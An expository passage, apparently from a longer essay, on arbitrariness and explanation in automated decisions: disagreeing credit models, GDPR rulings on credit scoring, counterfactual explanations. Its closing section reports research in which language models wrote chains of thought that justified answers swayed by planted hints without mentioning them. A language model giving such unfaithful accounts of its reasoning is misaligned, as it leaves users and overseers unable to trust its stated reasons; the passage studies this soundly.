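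Patients also want different things. A system that ranks treatments by how long people survive could be correct and still put the wrong one first for someone who cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma therefore recommend that such systems offer several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, and that the doctor discuss them with the patient. They point out that the doctor can do this without being able to explain the algorithm, as long as she can explain what each treatment would involve.

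## Two credit models, equally accurate, that disagree about the same applicant

Hatherley's doctor received different diagnoses for identical patients from the old and new versions of one system. A bank can face a similar conflict before it has installed any model. Suppose it trains two models on its records of past loans, then tests them on 1,000 other borrowers, knowing which of them repaid. Each model is wrong about 100 of them. The bank keeps one model and deletes the other. When Nadia applies for a loan, the model it kept rejects her, although the deleted one would have approved her.

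Two equally accurate credit models can disagree about the same applicant because accuracy depends on how many errors a model makes, not on which applicants they affect. Each model can only approve or refuse, so the two disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each makes 100 errors, the number of disagreements is 200 minus twice the number of errors they share.

| Borrowers both models get wrong | Only the first is wrong | Only the second is wrong | Disagreements |
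| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If the two models made their errors independently, the bank should expect them to share ten, since 10 per cent of 10 per cent of 1,000 is 10. Real models usually share more, because some borrowers are hard for any model to predict. However many errors they share, each model is right in exactly half of the disagreements, so overall accuracy gives the bank no reason to believe one rather than the other about Nadia. Two perfect models could never disagree, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which uses medical data, describes error as the "space" in which disagreement can occur.

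### Where the disagreement comes from

A neural network starts training with random weights, and the training algorithm usually processes the examples in a random order. The computer generates both from a number called the random seed, so a different seed produces a different network. Changing the seed often barely affects accuracy. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), image classifiers with different random starting values averaged 86.7 per cent accuracy on a standard collection of photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

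A model also depends on the sample of past borrowers and on many small choices by its developers, such as how many years of records to use or what to do when an applicant's income is missing. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, created an artificial dataset in which half the cases were coin flips, so good models should have split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 models with various settings and seeds on a single sample, and these models agreed far too often. When they trained just 200 models, each on a different random selection from the sample, the models came much closer to an even split. Models can therefore agree because they all learned the same chance patterns in one sample.

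Some of those accidents happened to the borrowers themselves. A borrower with a 10 per cent chance of defaulting either defaults or doesn't, and the bank records only the outcome. If a few more borrowers had lost their jobs and defaulted, the same procedure would have produced a different model. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) points out that the bank can't remove this source of variation by making its training procedure perfectly repeatable.

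Two models can also make the same decision about an applicant but disagree about the risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that approve and refuse exactly the same people, yet put one person's risk at 9.3 per cent and 40.0 per cent. That difference would affect the person's interest rate if the bank set it by risk. Models can even produce identical outputs for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two such credit-scoring models, one influenced by gender and the other relying on facts such as income and tax history.

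### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure the problem. They take the most accurate model as the baseline and call another model "competing" if its error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than a chosen tolerance. They allow some tolerance because a model that does slightly worse on past cases may do better on future ones.

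- **Ambiguity** is the share of people to whom at least one competing model gives a different answer from the baseline.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of answers that would change if the bank replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

Their example is easy to follow with 100 invented borrowers. Those with only a mortgage or only a car loan repay. Those with neither default because they have no experience of managing debt, and those with both default because they are overstretched. The bank uses models that add or subtract points for each existing loan and approve anyone whose total is above a cut-off. No model of this kind can get all four groups right, and the best four each get one group wrong.

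| Borrowers | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 with neither loan | Default | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 25 with a mortgage only | Repay | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 25 with a car loan only | Repay | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 25 with both | Default | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All four models are 75 per cent accurate. With A as the baseline and the tolerance set at zero, replacing A with B changes the answers for the 25 people with only a car loan and the 25 with both loans. Replacing A with either C or D also changes 50 answers, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. But every borrower would get a different answer from at least one of the other three models, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent.

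Marx and colleagues also proved that the discrepancy can't exceed the tolerance plus twice the baseline's error rate. For Nadia's bank, with a 10 per cent error rate and a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 21 per cent, or 210 people in 1,000.

### How often real models disagree

The best simple model that Marx and colleagues could train on public data about defendants whom COMPAS had scored was wrong about a third of the time. Switching to another model whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher changed up to 17 per cent of the predictions (the discrepancy), well below the theoretical limit of about 66 per cent. For 44 per cent of defendants, at least one of these models gave a different prediction from the best model (the ambiguity). Across eight American criminal-justice datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

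A person counts towards ambiguity even if only one model in thousands would change the decision about her, and Marx and colleagues deliberately searched for such models. When they trained 1,100 models in the ordinary way, varying one kind of setting, they found an ambiguity of only 10 per cent on the COMPAS data. The ambiguity among models a bank might realistically build is probably between the two results, since developers vary more than one kind of setting but don't search for a model that would refuse a particular person.

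In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement between models than they had feared. They trained 78 similarly accurate models as possible replacements for RisCanvi, a program that prison staff in Catalonia have used to assess prisoners since 2009. Two of these models, drawn at random, gave the same answer for 91 per cent of prisoners, even though the models weighted the facts about a prisoner quite differently. About 30 per cent of prisoners would get a different answer from at least one model, and most of them were close to the cut-off. One reason for the agreement may be that the researchers accepted only models that never lowered a prisoner's estimated risk because of an unfavourable fact and that had similar error rates across groups.

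Credit data show a similar pattern. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, compared the best model on each of nine datasets with others that performed nearly as well. On average, 6.2 per cent of the other models disagreed with the best one about a person with the more common outcome, and 13.8 per cent about a person with the rarer outcome, which in lending is usually default. Near the cut-off, 50 to 80 per cent disagreed. Cavus counted a model as nearly as good if its AUC was within 5 per cent of the best. That standard is loose, so some of these conflicts come from models that a bank would have reason to reject.

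George and colleagues studied 13 million American mortgages. They used a first model's predictions to simulate which borrowers might have fallen behind, retrained the model on the simulated records many times, and measured how much each borrower's predicted risk moved. It typically moved by less than one percentage point for 98 per cent of borrowers, but by about 15 points for the most affected borrower. The method relies on the first model's estimate of each person's risk, and in tests on partly simulated data it underestimated some of the largest movements. Even so, most people get much the same prediction whichever good model the bank trains, though a minority, including Nadia, do not.

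### Picking and choosing

The bank had to keep one of the models, and their scores gave it no reason to prefer either. How anyone can act rationally in this position is an old puzzle, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry ass stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. As Champagne explains in *Don't Be an Ass* (2015), al-Ghazali had already described a man facing two equally tempting dates, and concluded that people must have a capacity to select one of two similar things.

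Leibniz denied that people ever select without a preference, because he thought that tiny perceptions always incline them towards one option. Champagne objects that philosophers tend to invoke such influences just to save the theory that reasons settle every decision. Nisbett and Wilson found that shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings favoured the right-hand pair, which suggests that Leibniz was sometimes right about the psychology. But the position of that pair caused the shoppers to take it without giving them a reason to prefer it. They still behaved sensibly, so people can select rationally without a reason for taking one option over another, whether or not an unnoticed influence affects which one they take.

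In 1977 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this *picking*. People *choose* when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when their preferences don't favour any option. Their standard example is a shopper facing identical tins of soup, who would go home with nothing if she insisted on a reason to take one rather than another. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone argues that picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing. It would be silly to ask the shopper what was so good about her tin, but fair to ask whether the tins really were the same.

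Picking can also be rational when the options differ. Someone who knows there is treasure behind one of two identical doors should open one, even though which one they open matters a great deal. Someone booking a hotel may reasonably take any decent one because comparing them all would take the whole evening.

The bank is more like the person facing the doors, because one of its models is right about Nadia but the bank can't tell which. However, it may have stopped looking for differences between the models too soon. Suppose Nadia is self-employed, and the deleted model was much better at predicting whether self-employed people repay. The bank would have had a reason to choose that model, at least for applicants like her. Equal overall accuracy justifies picking only if the bank has made a reasonable effort to find other relevant differences and found none.

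The bank may have refused Nadia for a reason relevant to lending, since the model applied its formula to her file and the formula may use only sensible facts. But the refusal may still be arbitrary in the mild sense that approval was equally well supported. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that Emily Black and colleagues called this a "crisis of justifiability". If the bank cites its model's accuracy to defend the refusal, Nadia can cite the equal accuracy of the model that would have approved her.

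Two models aren't enough to show that the evidence about her is evenly balanced, though. The bank could train 200 equally accurate models and count how many would approve her. If 100 would, the evidence does look evenly balanced. If 190 would, her refusal looks more like a quirk of the model the bank happened to keep.

### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary refusal by a private lender doesn't in itself wrong the applicant. She can't object just because the model was wrong about her, since every method makes some mistakes. She might object that the lender's method serves its own aims badly, for example by turning away good customers. But then the lender would have to owe it to her to pursue its own profits efficiently, and it is hard to see why it would. If the lender refused her because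 of her race, or had promised to use other criteria, the discrimination or the broken promise would wrong her.

Creel and Hellman think the situation changes when many lenders make the same decision. Suppose 60 per cent of good models would approve Nadia and 40 per cent would refuse her, and she applies to five banks. If each bank has independently trained its own model, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If all five use the same model, it is 40 per cent. She would get three approvals on average either way, but a person who needs one loan is far worse off with the shared model.

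Being unable to borrow anywhere can seriously damage someone's life, so Creel and Hellman hold that it requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even a rule that served the lenders well might not justify excluding someone so completely. In hiring, more than a third of the hundred largest American companies were using the same screening product by 2021. Having several suppliers may not help, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, including relying on misleading cues as the X-ray systems did.

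This argument is convincing about markets, but it depends on the applicant being able to go elsewhere. A prisoner in Catalonia can't choose another prison service, so even a single model has the effect of a monopoly there. Public authorities may also owe people non-arbitrary treatment in a way that private lenders don't.

I would be easy, too, for a private bank to do better by Nadia.

With some extra computing time, the bank could find out whether most of its good models would have approved the applicant. If it never checks, it is being careless about something important to her. Creel and Hellman could reply that the carelessness wrongs her, not the arbitrariness, but she would have a legitimate complaint either way.

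### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to let the models vote. In the example with the mortgages and car loans, each model is wrong about different people. For each group, three of the four models are right, so a majority vote makes no mistakes. But a vote can't correct mistakes that most of the models share, and real models share many. Voting also replaces one formula that people may be able to read with dozens that are hard to follow together. And if every bank bought the same combined model, Nadia would again get the same answer everywhere.

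A majority vote also gives the same decision whether the models split 101 to 99 or 200 to 0. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a *conflict ratio*, the share of models on the losing side. If 120 of 200 models approve Nadia and 80 refuse her, the ratio is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. The bank could pass such cases to a person instead of deciding them automatically. When George and colleagues set aside the least stable predictions in three partly simulated datasets, the remaining predictions were typically more accurate, although the benefit varied a lot.

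Abstaining leaves the applicant without a loan while she waits. The delays would also affect some groups more than others. In the mortgage data, borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to have unstable predictions. In Marx and colleagues' data on violent reoffending, 72.9 per cent of African-Americans could get conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2 per cent of white people.

A bank can also look for a less discriminatory model among the equally accurate ones, which gives it a reason for a choice that would otherwise be arbitrary. Singh and Castillo searched among models within one percentage point of their best and found some whose error rates differed by no more than about five points between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. But more than one model may meet both criteria. Marx and colleagues found 102 that were nearly tied on both accuracy and equal treatment of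 racial groups. A firm can also use its freedom of choice to make its model look fairer than it is. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) mentions an analysis in which choices about design and evaluation gave one model very different fairness scores.

Singh and Castillo prefer to give prisoners the benefit of the doubt by assigning each one the lowest of the 78 models' risk estimates. With this rule, the models wrongly flagged 27.8 per cent of the people who didn't reoffend, compared with 43.0 per cent for similar models trained without the rule or the search for fairer models. But they missed 31.1 per cent of those who did reoffend, up from 17.0 per cent. The researchers defend this trade because a false alarm deprives a prisoner of his liberty. The rule suits lending less well. If the bank with four models approved everyone whom at least one model approved, all 100 people would get loans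 and 50 would default.

Creel and Hellman recommend a lottery in which the lender draws one model at random from a set of good ones for each applicant. The random seed was already a lottery in a sense, but the bank drew it once and applied the result to everybody. Drawing again for each decision keeps anyone from being refused everywhere because of one model's quirks, and on average it is as accurate as using any single model from the set.

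A lottery can be less accurate than a vote, however. In the four-model example, the lottery would be wrong about a quarter of the borrowers on average, while the vote would be wrong about none. If 190 of 200 models would approve Nadia, a lottery still gives her a needless 5 per cent chance of refusal. Singh and Castillo add that people tend to dislike randomised decisions. A lottery therefore makes most sense in nearly tied votes, where nobody can say that the losing applicant had the better claim.

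### Would loan officers do any better?

Defenders of automation can point out that two loan officers might well disagree about Nadia too. This is probably true, given how inconsistent judges and clinicians are, and it would be unfair to compare the bank's model with an imaginary officer who always gives the right answer. But when officers disagree, an applicant refused by one can try another. A single model that replaces thousands of officers takes away that second chance. Trying another bank wouldn't have helped an applicant, though, if its officers had the same prejudice.

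Models are also easier to test than people. A bank can retrain its model 200 times and count how many versions would approve Nadia, so it has little excuse for not knowing that her case was close.

Passing close cases to an officer helps only if the officer adds something. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether disagreements between models affect the final human decision. An officer who sees only the score from the model the bank kept may repeat its refusal. An officer who knows the models disagree can ask Nadia for information that none of them had, such as a signed contract with a new client, which would give the officer a reason to approve or refuse her application.

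## A refused phone contract in Austria: what reasons are owed for an automated decision

Nadia could have sent the bank her new contract at once if she had known that her irregular income was the problem. An applicant who is told only that she was refused can't tell whether to supply more documents, correct a mistake in her file or complain of discrimination. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people in the European Union some rights to this kind of information. The leading case on what those rights include began when an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month.

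### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

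Companies could have avoided these duties by dividing the work between them. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay by placing her in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did. When OQ asked about her score, SCHUFA told her what it was and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

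In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the bank would have had a duty to give OQ information it did not have, while SCHUFA, which calculated the score and had the information, would have had no duty to give it to her.

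This was a sensible way to close the gap, although "draws strongly", like Montana's "reasonable and proper", does not state a criterion. A score that settles almost every application clearly qualifies. If a bank departed from the score in a third of cases, a court would have to judge whether it still drew on the score strongly enough.

### Ten euros a month

The Austrian woman, CK, was refused her phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had given her a score and said that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her.

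In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more, and when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, officials replied that the company had already complied. She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. It should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

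The Vienna court had a particular reason to want a check. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score showing very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. If both were genuine, the equal weighting the company described cannot fully explain the refusal.

The Vienna court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the EU, which answered them on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The EU judges reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so the information they receive must be good enough for that purpose. CK therefore had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

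Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The complexity of the calculations would not excuse the company from explaining them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the result the company had sent her differed from the one behind the refusal, it would also have to explain the difference.

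A formula alone would not have helped CK much, as the judges rightly said, but the expert had asked for it so that someone could check the explanation. A short, simple explanation such as "equal weighting" is easy to get wrong or to fake. The ruling on trade secrets partly deals with this problem. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally defeat the applicant's request. The authority or court can compare the explanation with the formula, which nobody did in *State v. Loomis*, but applicants are protected only if they actually do so.

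### The law in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had not yet agreed its own. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies as the court has interpreted it.

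Article 22 doesn't cover decisions in which a person really weighs the score against other evidence. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these decisions. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring systems. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation if she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

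The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to give companies more time. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for certain duties concerning high-risk uses like credit scoring. Article 86 is separate from the main duties on high-risk systems, so the new date doesn't by itself determine when people can start to rely on Article 86.

### How a counterfactual explanation works

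The judges' suggestion that a company could describe the effect of different data resembles what computer scientists call a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how a system's output would have changed if some of the input had been different. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 that companies could use such statements to explain automated decisions.

Suppose that a lender gives applicants 10 points for each €1,000 of monthly income and 5 for each year at their current address, and takes off 5 for each €1,000 of debt. It also takes 8 points off women. Anyone with at least 40 points gets a loan. Nadia earns €3,000 a month, has lived at her address for four years and owes €2,000, so her score is 30 + 20 − 10 − 8 = 32. The lender refuses her, but any one of these changes would have reversed the decision:

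| What would have been different | Change in points | New score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income of €3,800 a month, not €3,000 | +8 | 40 |
| Debts of €400, not €2,000 | +8 | 40 |
| Six years at her address, not four | +10 | 42 |
| A man, not a woman | +8 | 40 |

A program can find such changes by trying altered versions of Nadia's application until the system approves one. It needs only the system's outputs, so the method also works on a neural network that nobody understands. Programs usually search for the approved version most similar to the original, but there is no obvious way to measure similarity here. The formula doesn't determine whether €800 more income is a smaller change than €1,600 less debt.

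All four explanations are true, and the lender would probably prefer to tell Nadia about her income. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking". A company could follow the judges' suggestion exactly and still omit the most important fact about its formula.

### Three purposes of an explanation

The explanation Nadia needs depends on what she wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes between explanations that justify a system, those that show someone how to succeed next time, and those that enable someone to contest a decision.

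Justifying a system means showing that an organisation may use it on everyone it will affect. This requires evidence about its overall record, its fairness and whether it predicts the right thing. A program that predicts the cost of patients' care, for example, may be a poor guide to how much care they need. Nadia can't audit any of this herself, so experts have to produce the evidence and the public has to be able to trust those experts. Computational reliabilists' reliability indicators are evidence of this kind, and she can't learn anything from them about her own application.

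Huang and Grote use the term *recourse* for showing someone how to succeed next time. It assumes that the refusal was sound and that the lender wants to help. Nadia can act on the advice about her income, but not on the news that a man would have got the loan. Even sensible advice can fail, because changing one thing often changes others. Suppose she moves to another city for a job that pays €3,800 a month. She now gets 38 points for her income but loses the 20 for her old address, so her score falls to 20.

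*Contestability* means that a person has enough information to give grounds for demanding that a decision about her be revoked. Huang and Grote use "revoked" broadly, to include reviewing the decision or running the procedure again, and they require only enough evidence of a serious possible error to justify a review. Here the applicant and the lender are opponents, because Nadia suspects a mistake and the lender may prefer that she not find it.

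The last line of the table is the most valuable for this purpose. The facts an applicant can easily change are seldom the ones a lender has no right to consider, so a single explanation will rarely serve both recourse and contestability. The Court of Justice wanted CK to be able to contest her refusal, but much of the research on counterfactual explanations has aimed at recourse. Advice to earn more would not have told CK why the same company rated her so differently.

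### Which errors such explanations reveal

Counterfactual explanations are most useful for exposing discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To challenge the rejections, he needed to know that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help show that it was irrelevant. The same explanation would be much less useful to an applicant who had the same test result but no such reports.

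Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A Black woman who was rejected might also have been rejected if she had been a white woman or a Black man, but accepted if she had been a white man. Changing only her race or only her sex would not reveal this. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 combinations, too many to sensibly send to an applicant.

A system can also use a pattern that holds for most people but not for the person it is assessing. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's program rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the program would have rated his risk lower if he ate meat. This makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Even if the program is right about 95 per cent of patients,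 he has good grounds to think he is among the other 5 per cent. He can see this only if he knows a fair amount about iron, diet and his own illness.

Counterfactual explanations are a clumsy way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. If the bank told her that a lower ratio of debt to income would have got her the mortgage, she might spot the error, since she could work out that her ratio was already low enough. If it told her instead that larger savings would have got her the mortgage, she would learn nothing about the error. The bank could much more easily show her the file and ask whether it was correct. The Court of Justice of the EU treats access to the data as a separate right, so CK did not have to rely on an explanation to find such mistakes.

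Counterfactual explanations also can't reveal that equally good models would have decided differently, because they describe only the model in use. Huang and Grote's definition of contestability leaves room for disclosing this, because it is based on information rather than explanation. They give a model's uncertainty about a decision as an example of useful information.

### Letting applicants ask the questions

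Huang and Grote propose letting applicants test a limited number of changes of their own choosing. Nadia could ask what would have happened if she had been a man, and Behm could ask about his personality test. This would make it harder for a company to choose only convenient explanations, and it would draw on what only the applicant knows.

The number of questions has to be limited because the answers can reveal personal information about other people or allow someone to reconstruct the system. Nadia already knows her score and the facts in her application, so if the lender's replies included the new scores, four well-chosen questions would reveal every weight in the formula. She would need more if the lender answered only "approved" or "refused". But with a strict limit, she may use up her questions before she finds the problem.

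She might also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache, who knows her own life but not which part of it could be the cause. They suggest case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help, an idea they take from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. Employing them would cost money, and applicants who already have advantages might learn fastest how to game the system.

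CK's case shows another weakness in the proposal. If the company runs the system and also reports the answers, Nadia has to take its word for them. A regulator would need to repeat some of the questions on the system the company uses. With that addition, the proposal seems well worth trying, at least for decisions about jobs, housing and large loans.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

The court found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, but philosophers disagree about whether people have such a right regardless of the law. Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that they do. People spend much of their lives dealing with institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid. To look after themselves, they need to be able to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue those interests within the rules, which she calls *informed self-advocacy*. This requires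 knowing what the rules are, why the institution has them and how it applied them. Opaque systems can deprive people of this knowledge. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations because explanations are necessary to protect an important interest and the burden of providing them is tolerable.

Critics such as Elanor Taylor (2024) and Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg (2025) doubt that institutions should have to meet such a demand. Huang and Grote summarise the criticism as saying that a right to an explanation would require far more transparency than people expect from service industries, public policy or even good science. Karlan and Kugelberg deny that there is such a right. Their objection is related to the complaint that people hold machines to a double standard.

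The cost of giving reasons matters, and it would be absurd to provide a case worker for every €10 phone contract. But low standards elsewhere may only show that institutions have been allowed to explain too little. The cost also depends on what kind of explanation people ask for. It costs a bank almost nothing to rerun an application with one fact changed.

Taylor also argues that the available explanations can't do what their defenders want, because they may leave out the context of a decision or fail to identify what made the difference to it. Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo add that most people lack the statistical knowledge to interpret them. Taylor would rather assess automated systems by their effects on society, while Grote and Paulo want independent institutions to check the systems for safety, much as regulators check medicines.

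This is the more damaging objection, because a useless explanation isn't worth even a small burden, and Dun & Bradstreet's first explanation was worse than useless. But the objection is weaker against some explanations than others. Nadia needs no statistics to understand that a man with the same finances would have got the loan. Checking a system's overall effects doesn't replace telling her this. Huang and Grote object that these alternatives leave individuals with no means of acting for themselves, and a person wronged by a generally good system does need some way to say so.

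### Accurate systems and the people who use them

Some philosophers think explanations matter little if a system is accurate enough. Alex London argues that doctors shouldn't prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one if that would harm patients. Maya Krishnan argues that organisations can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without understanding how the system works. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies that such arguments fail by their own standard, since what matters is the quality of the final decisions, and people often use accurate systems badly.

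In one study he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help. With advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, they were right 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also trust a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

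These results show that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but they don't establish that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman accepts that current explanations are typically inadequate. The results also have little bearing on a fully automated refusal, where no person decides how much to trust the score. His other argument, that organisations use explanations to find and correct mistakes, fits CK's case better. The apparent conflict between Dun & Bradstreet's two assessments was discovered only because she kept asking.

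Buijsman proposes that organisations use opaque systems in ways that let a person explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, a program could pick out applications for an officer to check more closely. If she found three unpaid phone bills, she could refuse the contract because of the bills, whatever had led the program to pick out that application.

### Supporting reasons and operative reasons

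The unpaid bills would be a supporting reason for the refusal, but an accurate explanation of an automated system may not provide one. Suppose the phone company had truthfully told CK that it refused her because she applied at three in the morning. She would know the operative reason, and could confirm it by asking what would have happened if she had applied at noon. She would still be entitled to ask what the time of day has to do with paying a phone bill. This is why some people argue that automated decisions should be *justifiable*, not just explainable.

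German law already has a similar requirement. Under its scoring rules, which the Court of Justice of the EU quotes in the SCHUFA case, the data must be demonstrably relevant to the behaviour in question, and a score cannot be based on addresses alone. A company could meet the first requirement with statistics. If people who apply at night default more often, the hour of CK's application slightly raises the probability that she will default. But the company learns little about her from it, and would have had the same evidence if she had never missed a payment.

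A supporting reason isn't enough either if the company finds it afterwards. Someone who searches a long file for something to hold against an applicant will usually find it. The officer who found the unpaid bills might have refused anyone the program picked out, and the parole studies suggest that she could do this without noticing. One precaution is to mix the selected applications with others and not tell her which ones the program selected. The court's insistence on the principles "actually applied" addresses the same danger. CK needed to know what had led to the refusal so that she could check it, and why it was a reason to refuse her so that she could dispute it.

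### Could a decision without criteria meet the legal standard?

If a shop assistant had refused CK on a hunch he couldn't explain, she would have had no claim under Article 22, which covers only automated decisions. The right she won in Luxembourg would not have helped her, though discrimination law might have.

Whether companies can use an opaque network for decisions like this depends on how strictly courts read the judgment. A strict reading would rule it out, because nobody can state the principles by which such a network turns an application into a score, and the judges refused to accept complexity as an excuse. But the judges also thought it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which an engineer can find out without knowing the network's criteria. This lenient reading seems more plausible, since the judges were asking for something CK could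 use, not a complete theory of the system.

Even on the lenient reading, the company has to describe the relevant differences in terms that the applicant can understand. It can do this if the network uses income, debts and years at an address. If a network refused people after analysing recordings of their voices, the company might only be able to say that a slightly different pattern of sound would have led to a contract. That would not tell CK what had counted against her or how to dispute it, and it probably would not satisfy the court.

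A company that passes this test still has to deal with her objection. Article 22 entitles her to human intervention, which would be pointless if the reviewer could only read the score back to her. He might say that the system is right about 90 per cent of applicants and that nothing she has told him sets her apart from the others. That is the kind of supporting reason a hatchery manager has for trusting a chick sexer, and it may be good enough for a €10 phone contract. But if CK shows him ten years of bills paid on time, he can no longer say that nothing sets her apart, and he needs a better reason to refuse her.

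## Language models that state their reasons

A language model could have given the reviewer at CK's phone company a reason to refuse her within seconds, or a reason to accept her if he had asked for one. Because a language model can supply criteria for any decision, people who rely on one need to know whether the criteria it states are the ones that determined its answer.

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text may explain the answer better than a judge's opinion written after she has made up her mind explains her decision. A language model produces text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. But the model could also get its answer directly from the question, in which case the reasoning makes no difference. Researchers call a chain of thought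 *faithful* if it accurately reports what influenced the answer.

### Planted hints

The usual way to test faithfulness is to add a biasing influence to the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave the models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and in one version they arranged the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and wrote an argument for it. In another version, the user suggested an answer. Biases like these lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported biased answers, only one mentioned the bias. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly praised a pair of stockings without mentioning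 its position.

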